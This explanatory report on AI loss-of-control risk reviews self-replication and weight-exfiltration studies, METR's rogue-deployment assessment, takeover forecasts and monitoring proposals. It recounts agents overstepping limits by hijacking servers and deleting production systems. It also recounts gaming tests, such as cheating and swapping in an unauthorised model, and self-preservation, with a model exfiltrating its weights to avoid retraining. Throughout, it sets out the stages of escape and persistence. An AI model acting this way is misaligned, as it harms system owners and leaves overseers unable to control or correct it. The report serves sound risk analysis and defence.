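The two influences may work together, however. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* covers an earlier Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to cheat in training went on to sabotage research into detecting misaligned AI. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was allowed, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. One interpretation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to behave like the rule-breaking characters in its training text.

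### Correcting an agent that has no goal of its own

The best-supported explanation for the intrusions of 2026 is that agents were stuck on a task that training had taught them not to give up, and in Anthropic's cases biased reasoning made this worse. The evidence that agents seek survival for its own sake or imitate stories comes mainly from staged scenarios. This is only partly reassuring, because the agents at Hugging Face took over production servers just to get a passing mark, and their lack of a larger plan made no difference to the company.

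Why an agent oversteps matters to the people who have to fix the problem. An agent with a lasting goal has a reason to behave well during tests and to resist attempts to change it, while an agent that is merely stuck does not. So far, modest changes such as permission to give up, a blunt statement of the facts or a clear instruction about scope have had large effects on stuck agents.

Training also helps. Anthropic now creates tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only for accepting failure. When it retrained a partly trained Mythos 5 with more tasks designed to teach such limits, the model's average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

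Good behaviour after such training can still be misleading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent had learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Similarly, a model that stops when a task is impossible may have learned to respect limits, or it may have learned only to recognise tests in which stopping earns the reward.

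Training a model not to overstep can also make it less usable. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of its impossible tasks and one without them. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and the alignment tests of the time showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic released that version. The company now considers this a mistake.

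## Self-replication: whether an AI can copy itself and keep running

In the intrusions of 2026, developers and testers could halt the agents by ending the runs. They could not do this to a model that had set up a copy of itself on someone else's machines. Researchers call this possibility autonomous replication and adaptation. It involves four abilities that people often treat as one:

- *Self-exfiltration* is a model copying its own weights out of the systems of the company that holds them. The agent needs access to the weights, which most agents don't have, and must get a very large file past the company's security.
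- *Self-replication* is an agent setting up a working copy of a model and its harness on another machine. The agent needs a machine with enough fast memory, a way into it, and the skill to install and start the software.
- *Persistence* is keeping the copy running. Somebody has to go on paying for the machine, or its owner has to go on not noticing.
- *Adaptation* is coping with change, such as a closed account, a missing program or a repaired flaw.

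A model can have some of these abilities without the others. If its weights are open, so that anyone can download them, it can replicate without self-exfiltration. Stolen weights cannot run until somebody loads them onto suitable chips. An agent could also copy just its harness, but that copy would still depend on the developer's servers.

A rogue copy could also run inside the company that built the model. According to the podcast host Wiblin, METR concluded in May 2026 that models could already run small rogue deployments of this kind. Such copies would use the company's own chips, so the company could still switch them off once it found them.

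### The Fudan studies

In 2024 and early 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tested their models on individual tasks that replication would require, and reported that the models could do only a few of the important ones. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai disputed this. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two open models, weaker than the companies' best, could already replicate.

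Their larger follow-up was *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They told 32 AI systems to copy themselves to a second machine and gave each ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if the copy ran and answered queries. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The two best succeeded in 70% of attempts, and a model with 14 billion weights, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Models with higher general ability tended to do better.

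Pan and colleagues tested the whole process, which the companies had not done. They also left out some of the necessary software, so that the agents had to work out what was missing. But they gave every agent a credential for a machine that already had the right chips, and nobody tried to stop the copying. The number of attempts was also small, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%.

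In other scenarios, some systems copied themselves to machines with little disk space or restricted network access. Some also avoided being shut down, but the researchers had instructed them to. In another scenario, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. These examples show what can happen under favourable conditions, but not how often it would. The "red line" in the first paper's title is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean that the models could escape.

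### RepliBench and the UK figures

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, divides replication into 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy and keeping it running. Some tasks require the agent to pass the identity checks that financial services require, or to buy computing power from a cloud provider. On 15 of the 20 groups, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

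AISI's latest published figures appear to be those in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which uses 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The figures predate the models behind the 2026 intrusions, so they probably understate what current models can do.

A 60% score on separate tasks can overstate an agent's chance of replicating. An agent with an independent 60% chance at each of four consecutive stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Retrying would improve its chances, but a failure that alerted somebody could end the attempt. Some stages are also harder than others. The best models did well at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, but struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real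 conditions.

Testing the parts separately can still help rank models by risk. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on 29 tasks covering misaligned motives, dangerous capabilities and evasion of monitoring. It multiplied the three scores together, so a model weak in any one of them gets a low combined score. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.84 (where 1 is a perfect match) with how often the models caused harm undetected in 400 simulated cases. For individual scenarios, the correlation was weaker, at 0.57. Such a ranking does not give the probability that any of the models could replicate.

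Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The two studies they assessed, from Fudan and AISI, point in opposite directions, but they tested different things. The Fudan researchers supplied the machine, while AISI's RepliBench also tests whether an agent can get one. The rating measures the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues add that fully realistic evidence may be impossible to gather responsibly. Such evidence would require releasing a self-copying agent onto the internet.

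Identity checks may already have become a weaker barrier. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that models could not reliably pass them to get cloud computing. That summer, Claude Mythos 5 set up accounts under invented identities in AISI's test. In Anthropic's own incident, however, it struggled to open an account on a software site, which is easier than passing a bank's identity checks.

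### The Palisade experiment

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether agents could combine hacking with self-replication. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine on a test network, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered queries.

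The agents running on Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba. The Qwen agents copied their own weights. The published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The last column of the table gives the rates with those runs included.

| Model | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate | Success rate with refusals included |
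|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
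| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring ability. Refusals are also not a dependable safeguard, because the Qwen models refused in some runs and not in others, and anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away.

The Claude models improved at replicating mainly because they got better at installing and starting a large model on an unfamiliar machine, rather than at breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and produced 29. Installing and starting a model is ordinary engineering work that AI companies want their models to do well, so this skill will probably keep improving even if nobody trains for replication.

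The 81% for Opus 4.6 is also not strictly a rate of self-replication, because the agent copied a weaker model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of itself. Any further copying would depend on that model, which succeeded in 19% of runs against the first machine. Its copies then succeeded in 9% of runs against a second machine and 6% against a third.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with one instruction at the start and no human help afterwards. The researchers then stopped the experiment. The demonstration shows that such a chain of copies is possible, but one success can't show how reliable the process is.

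The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before somebody shuts it down. A model that succeeds a third of the time needs more than three attempts at equally easy targets, and one that succeeds 6% of the time needs about 17. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Faster detection could stop the growth even if the models kept improving.

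### How far the results carry over

The experiment favoured the agents. The researchers told them to replicate and which machine to attack. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and the chips the copy would need, with no defensive software and nobody watching it. Air and colleagues acknowledge these limits and think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that have suitable chips and are also reachable and easy to break into.

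Outside experts made similar points in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He thought that criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic near-term concern than a model roaming the internet. He also argued that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too much computing power.

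Larger models are also harder to copy unnoticed. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and experts told Live Science that moving that much data through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Palisade responds that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Both points are reasonable, but Palisade's matters more for the largest models, because organisations with enough chips to run them often make such transfers routinely.

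The experiment used openly available weights, so it does not show whether an agent could copy a closed model's weights out of the company that guards them. This is a serious gap in assessing the risk from the most capable models. It matters less for open models, because their weights are already public and their developers cannot switch off the copies that other people run.

The best reason to take these results seriously is how fast the models are improving. Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in nine months, and OpenAI's from 0% to 33% in seven. Both companies have since released stronger models. Small models are catching up too. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4's 33% while running on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. It also did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, but the two models used different harnesses and there were too few runs to be sure of the difference.

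### Copies on household devices

*Import AI 467* (Clark, August 2026) describes a laboratory prototype, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that runs its own model on the machines it enters. Such a program would not depend on any developer's servers.

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from replicating on internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights can already do many of the individual steps, but make mistakes when combining them.

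GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on its servers, completed the whole self-replication process in simplified tests, as did stronger models. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Their prediction covers only the simplified tests, and replicating on real devices would be harder.

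They expect such copies to spread slowly, doubling in number over a period of days. Even so, if the number doubled every four days and nobody removed any, one copy would become about 180 in a month. Nobody could shut them all down from one central point. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to break into but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

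However, a model small enough for a television box is much less capable than the models that broke into Hugging Face. The copies that would be hardest to remove would therefore be the least able to do anything complicated, such as using their numbers to gain lasting control.

### Copying without being told to

An agent that can replicate when told to may have no tendency to do so on its own. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that tendency. In one of their two scenarios, agents had to keep an online service responsive during surges in traffic. The instructions did not mention copying, but the agents could start more copies of the service. Across the study, over half of the 21 models tested showed a marked tendency to make more copies than they needed.

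Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed this task in all ten trials. Qwen made more copies than necessary every time, 66 in total, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded the requirement. A test that recorded only success would have missed this difference. But when the researchers forbade agents to use up the system's resources, Claude still made copies in every trial, while the share of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini did so fell from 90% to 20%.

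Zhang and colleagues call this self-replication, but engineers normally add copies to handle heavy traffic, and the agents used a standard function of a system they had been asked to manage. Making too many copies wastes resources, and making any copies after being told not to is disobedience, but neither is the same as setting up a copy where the operator cannot reach it.

Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and others in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of test trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. A model can therefore have a strong propensity to exfiltrate its weights, at least in circumstances that researchers have created. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its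 own tests.

Newer models may be more likely to take some of the steps that replication could involve. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were simulated and took place during security exercises, so they show a tendency to break into systems, but not to self-replicate.

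As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a model copying its own weights out of a company without being told to. Published accounts of that year's intrusions describe agents taking credentials, code and data, but not model weights. In one of the nearest cases, according to Live Science, an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and took computing power to mine cryptocurrency without permission, but it is not reported to have copied itself. The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because several of the Claude intrusions went unnoticed for months.

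Even if an agent never copies itself, its access can also outlast it. At OpenAI, later agents used keys that earlier ones had left behind.

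## From a foothold to lasting control

As far as anyone has disclosed, none of the agents behind the intrusions of 2026 is still running where its developer cannot switch it off. The fear is that a later agent could turn unauthorised access into a position that people cannot take back. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Agents will sometimes gain access to computers that nobody allowed them to use.
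2. Some could keep running beyond their developer's reach.
3. Those agents could obtain enough computing power and money to matter.
4. They could outlast people's attempts to remove them.
5. They would use this position against human interests.

The conclusion requires all five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. Two people who disagree moderately about every premise can therefore differ by a factor of ten on how likely the conclusion is. The premises also tend to hold or fail together. For example, better long-term planning would help an agent stay out of reach, cover its costs and survive attempts to remove it.

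### Getting in and staying out of reach

The intrusions of 2026, including the four that Anthropic found, have largely settled that agents will sometimes get in. Nearly all of them happened in hacking tests where the agents were told to break into something, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary work. But the premise requires only that agents sometimes get in, and PocketOS lost its database during a routine job.

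Staying out of reach is harder than gaining a foothold. In laboratory tests, agents have copied open models to poorly defended machines, but there is no public case of a closed model copying its own weights out of a company unprompted. Because the most capable models are closed, an escaped agent would probably have to run on a weaker model than the one it used to escape.

This objection assumes that the companies' security would hold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, the blogger thezvi doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from exfiltrating itself. He also sees no reason to expect the damage to stay small if the company's best internal model got out. There is little public evidence either way.

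Stolen weights may also be becoming less important. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, points out that models' abilities increasingly depend on the computing power they use while working on a problem. An agent might therefore gain more from continued access to a provider's servers than from a copy of the weights. It would then not need to steal an enormous file, but the provider could cut it off.

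### METR's test inside four companies

An agent could also keep evading human control inside the company that built it. METR studied this possibility in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR then examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

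METR assessed agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did best where they could easily check their progress. In one benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take a person weeks. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the findings, adds that agents could take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for could, and use it to run more agents.

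The motive was mostly to finish the task, or to appear to. When one programming task was hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account had no credit left. It noted that the scorer tested only the output, searched online for someone offering a free model, and used that instead. An agent that runs short of computing power halfway through a job has a similar reason to take more.

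METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. The podcast's description of models pursuing "their own goals" therefore goes beyond the evidence.

The agents' opportunity depended on each company's safeguards, which caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

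OpenAI's research network provided a rough test of this that summer. Agents there acted for weeks without the knowledge of the company's leaders, but staff shut nearly all of them down within days of starting a serious investigation. These events fit both halves of METR's conclusion. The test was rough because OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running.

### Paying for computing power

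An escaped agent has to pay for the chips it runs on or steal them. Models have done well at simplified money-making tasks but badly at more realistic ones. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. Across four runs it made nothing. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco, where it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

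These failures are only partly reassuring, because keeping an agent running costs little. At $1 to $2 an hour for a suitable chip, $5,000 would run one copy of a small model for about 100 to 200 days without any income. An agent that steals computing power doesn't need money, and the agents in July collected cloud credentials and took over servers.

Growth would be harder. A thousand such copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, and the most capable models need many chips per copy. Stealing that much computing power would also give cloud providers and their customers a strong reason to investigate. There is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent could find the means to survive, but only weak evidence that it could find enough to become powerful.

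### Outlasting removal

The main published support for the idea that people might fail to remove an agent comes from RAND. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls, malware detection and similar tools essential, but think they may not be enough, particularly if the agent is detected late. Copies scattered across household devices, for example, would be hard to remove.

METR's findings are the best answer to this for now. To survive for weeks, an agent has to do many things correctly in a row, and one serious mistake is enough to get it caught. The agents that METR studied made obvious mistakes, including giving explanations that failed when checked. Anthropic's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling good plans for avoiding detection from bad ones. Of the five premises, this one has the most direct evidence against it. It is also the one that progress in AI is most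 likely to affect, because AI companies badly want agents that can plan well over long periods.

An agent may not have to resist removal if nobody wants to remove it. Bollinger and colleagues found that people check agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions without meaning to. They call this threat *institutional compromise* and contrast it with a *power-seeking agent* that escapes and gathers resources. Current systems already have the abilities that institutional compromise requires.

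Their example dates from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon Web Services received a routine bug to fix. It chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent had authorised access, and people recovered from the damage within a day. The case shows how much harm a trusted agent can do, but it is weak evidence that people would be unable to remove one.

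### Acting against human interests

The last premise doesn't depend on agents hating people, because an agent that keeps a hospital's servers to help with its task harms the hospital whatever it "feels" about it. Anthropic already knew about the biased reasoning and recklessness that contributed to the real break-ins in its own incidents, because it had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about each model.

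But a narrow task is unlikely to lead to lasting control. To evade removal for months and use its position against people, an agent would seem to need a goal that outlasts the task. Nobody has found good evidence of such a goal outside staged experiments. Instrumental convergence explains why an agent with such a goal would seek power, but not how it would acquire the goal.

A person could give an agent a lasting aim by deliberately releasing it with instructions to keep itself running and spread, even if training would not have produced such an aim. The harm would begin as misuse and could continue after the person lost the ability to call the agent back. This may be the easiest way to fill the gap in the argument, although the agent would still need money, chips and the ability to avoid removal.

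### Apollo's state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research reach a similar conclusion without requiring an agent to break in anywhere. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put ever more capable AI systems into defence, government and other high-stakes work, with wide affordances and permissions. Without careful management, they think society will probably reach a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems already have, or could get for themselves, everything they need to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it.

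Misalignment or a pure malfunction could trigger a loss of control. Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone will eliminate both, so they consider it "highly unlikely" that society would never face a loss-of-control threat. They do not estimate the probability of any particular scenario.

A simple model shows what their claim depends on. Suppose that in each year of the state of vulnerability there is a probability *h* that a trigger occurs and the safeguards fail to stop it. The probability of at least one such event in *n* years is then:

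1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If *h* is 1%, the chance that the event happens within a century is 63%. If *h* is 0.1%, the chance is about 10% within a century and 63% within a thousand years. As long as *h* stays above some fixed level greater than zero, the event eventually becomes nearly certain.

However, *h* may not stay above a fixed level. If it starts at 1% and halves every year as safeguards improve, the total probability over all future years is only about 2%. The claim that we are "highly unlikely" to avoid the threat is therefore too strong unless one assumes that safety never improves fast enough. Stix and colleagues implicitly accept that *h* can change, because they recommend keeping the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through threat modelling, testing before deployment, monitoring and emergency plans.

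Stix and colleagues also make a good case for expecting a serious accident if governments and companies keep giving AI agents access at the present rate, but a much weaker one for expecting an irreversible loss of control. A malfunction in a system that runs part of a power grid could easily cause billions of dollars of damage, but it would not tend to hide or resist repair, so it is unlikely to lead to permanent loss of control. Society could also face a threat of permanent loss of control without succumbing to it.

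### Why Anthropic raised its risk rating

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with its model Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In August the company raised the rating to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after those incidents were disclosed. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22.

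Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims to support the rating, which applies to catastrophic harm from misaligned models. thezvi lists the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. Two are self-exfiltration followed by autonomous operation, and a persistent rogue deployment inside the company. The others include sabotaging safety research and poisoning the training data of future models.

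The first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, which would let them undermine oversight without leaving signs. Finding no signs of serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none if a model could not misbehave without leaving them, but very weak evidence if it could. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one did.

According to thezvi, the claims taken together would have justified a rating of "very low", and Anthropic chose "low" to allow for uncertainty. He agrees with that choice and thinks it would be right even for someone who accepted every claim. But he questions the company's confidence that it would notice a misbehaving model, because it missed its own models' intrusions until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. This criticism is fair, since those agents were not trying to hide from Anthropic and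 the company had not read the evidence in its own records.

The assessment covers models as of July 15, 2026, including an unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios reports that Anthropic is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

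METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had access to a private version of the risk report and other non-public data for its review.

### How likely experts think a takeover is

The most alarming recent forecast comes from Paul Christiano. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped to invent the method of training models on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things as humans do today, and that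 anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He puts the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*, 2026). A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years. To reach 50%, the risk would have to rise to about 25% in each of the following two years, so he evidently expects it to grow quickly.

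In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also sees a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires such a system, his 10% estimate implies that one built in that time would have roughly a 3 in 10 chance of taking over. That fits his view that no single current approach offers better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

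Christiano expects AI companies to build the dangerous system themselves, give it the chips, and use it to develop its successors. He thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with or controlling it. His argument does not depend on an agent escaping through stolen passwords, so doubts about whether an agent could earn money or copy itself to a stranger's computer do little to weaken it.

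Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that the cause he worries about is reward hacking, which also helps to explain the 2026 intrusions. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

METR's researchers accept that agents overstep and could gain a small foothold, but they reject the claim that the models they examined could withstand a determined effort to remove them. Their disagreement with Christiano may be smaller than the words "low" and "high" suggest, because METR was assessing existing models and he was forecasting future ones.

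The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more fundamentally. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people and institutions let it do. Organisations usually adopt new technology slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI system will have to prove itself in less important decisions before anyone gives it authority over important ones. They also think that familiar methods, such as audits, fail-safes and limits on access, can keep even very capable systems under control. They can therefore accept that agents will sometimes break in, while denying that the break-ins would lead to lasting control.

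The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Familiar security work ended every intrusion that people discovered, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But OpenAI's agents became administrators of a server without anyone deciding to trust them, so institutions do not always control how much power an AI system gets. AI companies, where Christiano expects the danger to arise, have also adopted their own agents very quickly.

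In a separate 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events and no tested theory to base them on. This is a good objection to treating Christiano's 10% as a measurement, and it applies equally to estimates near zero. His numbers do show that he, a well-informed member of the board overseeing OpenAI, considers the danger urgent. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

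### Warning signs and emergency plans

People who disagree about how likely loss of control is can still agree on what to watch for, and the Institute for Security and Technology's graded warning signs are one starting point. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the institute in April, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urged policymakers to look beyond misuse. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws. An agent could also use that skill without anyone telling it to attack anything.

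More break-ins of the same kind would add little to what people already know. People would learn more if an agent kept its access after finishing its task, gathered computing power it had no immediate use for, or restored itself after someone had removed it, because any of these would be evidence of a longer-lasting goal. The OpenAI agents that regained administrator access in July did something close to the last of these, though they were still working on their test.

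Warnings are useful only if someone is required to act on them. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI companies write clear escalation procedures, rehearse them, and prepare containment measures they can use quickly. They want governments to agree on criteria for detecting loss of control, track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reports, and protect employees who raise concerns. They published this advice in July 2025, eleven months before OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue despite an alert.

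Outsiders can do some of the watching. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, intelligence and human rights investigations, and concluded that detecting loss of control from public information is partly feasible. They give priority to three kinds of evidence:

- transcripts in which users show an AI system deceiving or disobeying them
- signs that a system has made unexpected connections or copies
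- mismatches between what a system tells its operators and what it does

These methods cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most revealing records belong to AI companies and cloud providers. Bollinger and colleagues also could not check their framework against a confirmed case, because none existed when they published it in June 2026. They propose an international monitoring body funded from outside the industry, and agreements for cloud providers to share data with it.

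Of the incidents that followed, the malicious package that Claude published and the code that AISI's agent tried to add to an open-source project were in public view, but the break-in at Hugging Face and most of Claude's other intrusions were visible only in private logs. With public information alone, such a body would have caught a few of the year's cases early and missed most of the rest, so sharing company data may be the more valuable half of the proposal.

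### The cost of last-resort measures

If an agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it with little disruption. If it runs on rented machines, stopping it may require a cloud provider to cut off innocent customers. If it has spread widely and nobody knows where, the only options left are to shut down whole data centres or disconnect parts of the internet, and either would interrupt hospitals, payments and public services.

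Suppose that disconnecting a country's data centres for a day would cost $10 billion (an invented figure). Stix and colleagues estimated the damage at about $3 billion in a scenario where an AI system steals from banks, and at $14.4 trillion in one where biological weapons are released. The shutdown would cost more than three times as much as the theft, but it would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of the biological release by 0.07 percentage points. Officials might have to decide within hours, without knowing which of the two they were facing.

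The shutdown might also fail, because a single surviving copy abroad could start again, so several governments might have to act together. Defenders depend on AI too. Hugging Face detected its intruders with one AI system and analysed the attack with another, and a general shutdown could have deprived it of both.

Shutting down AI systems becomes more disruptive as organisations come to rely on them, which is why the pensions office in the earlier example could not use its off switch. Governments can limit this disruption by requiring essential services to keep enough trained staff and separate backups to work without AI for a while, and to practise doing so. These precautions would be worth having for ordinary outages alone, so even someone who thinks Christiano is badly wrong has a reason to support them.

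## Capability thresholds as warning lines

AI companies have written rules that should take effect when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, even if it has never done it. The level of ability that triggers such a rule is called a capability threshold. These rules should apply earlier than emergency plans, which take effect once an agent is out of control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published rules of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

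### How a threshold works

To set a threshold, a company names a dangerous ability, chooses a test for it, fixes a level, and decides what to do when a model reaches that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "if-then" relationship. If the risk reaches a certain level, the protections must reach a matching one, and a company that can't provide them should pause.

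The main advantage of capability thresholds is that a company decides where to set them, and what it will do when a model reaches one, before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. Thresholds also save effort, because a model that plainly cannot break into a bank does not need the precautions for one that can. But a threshold can be useless if it is vague or the consequence of reaching it is mild, however good the test is.

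Companies test their models only occasionally, so a model could cross a capability threshold between two tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore adds "alert thresholds", which are meant to trigger while the model is still some distance below the capability threshold itself.

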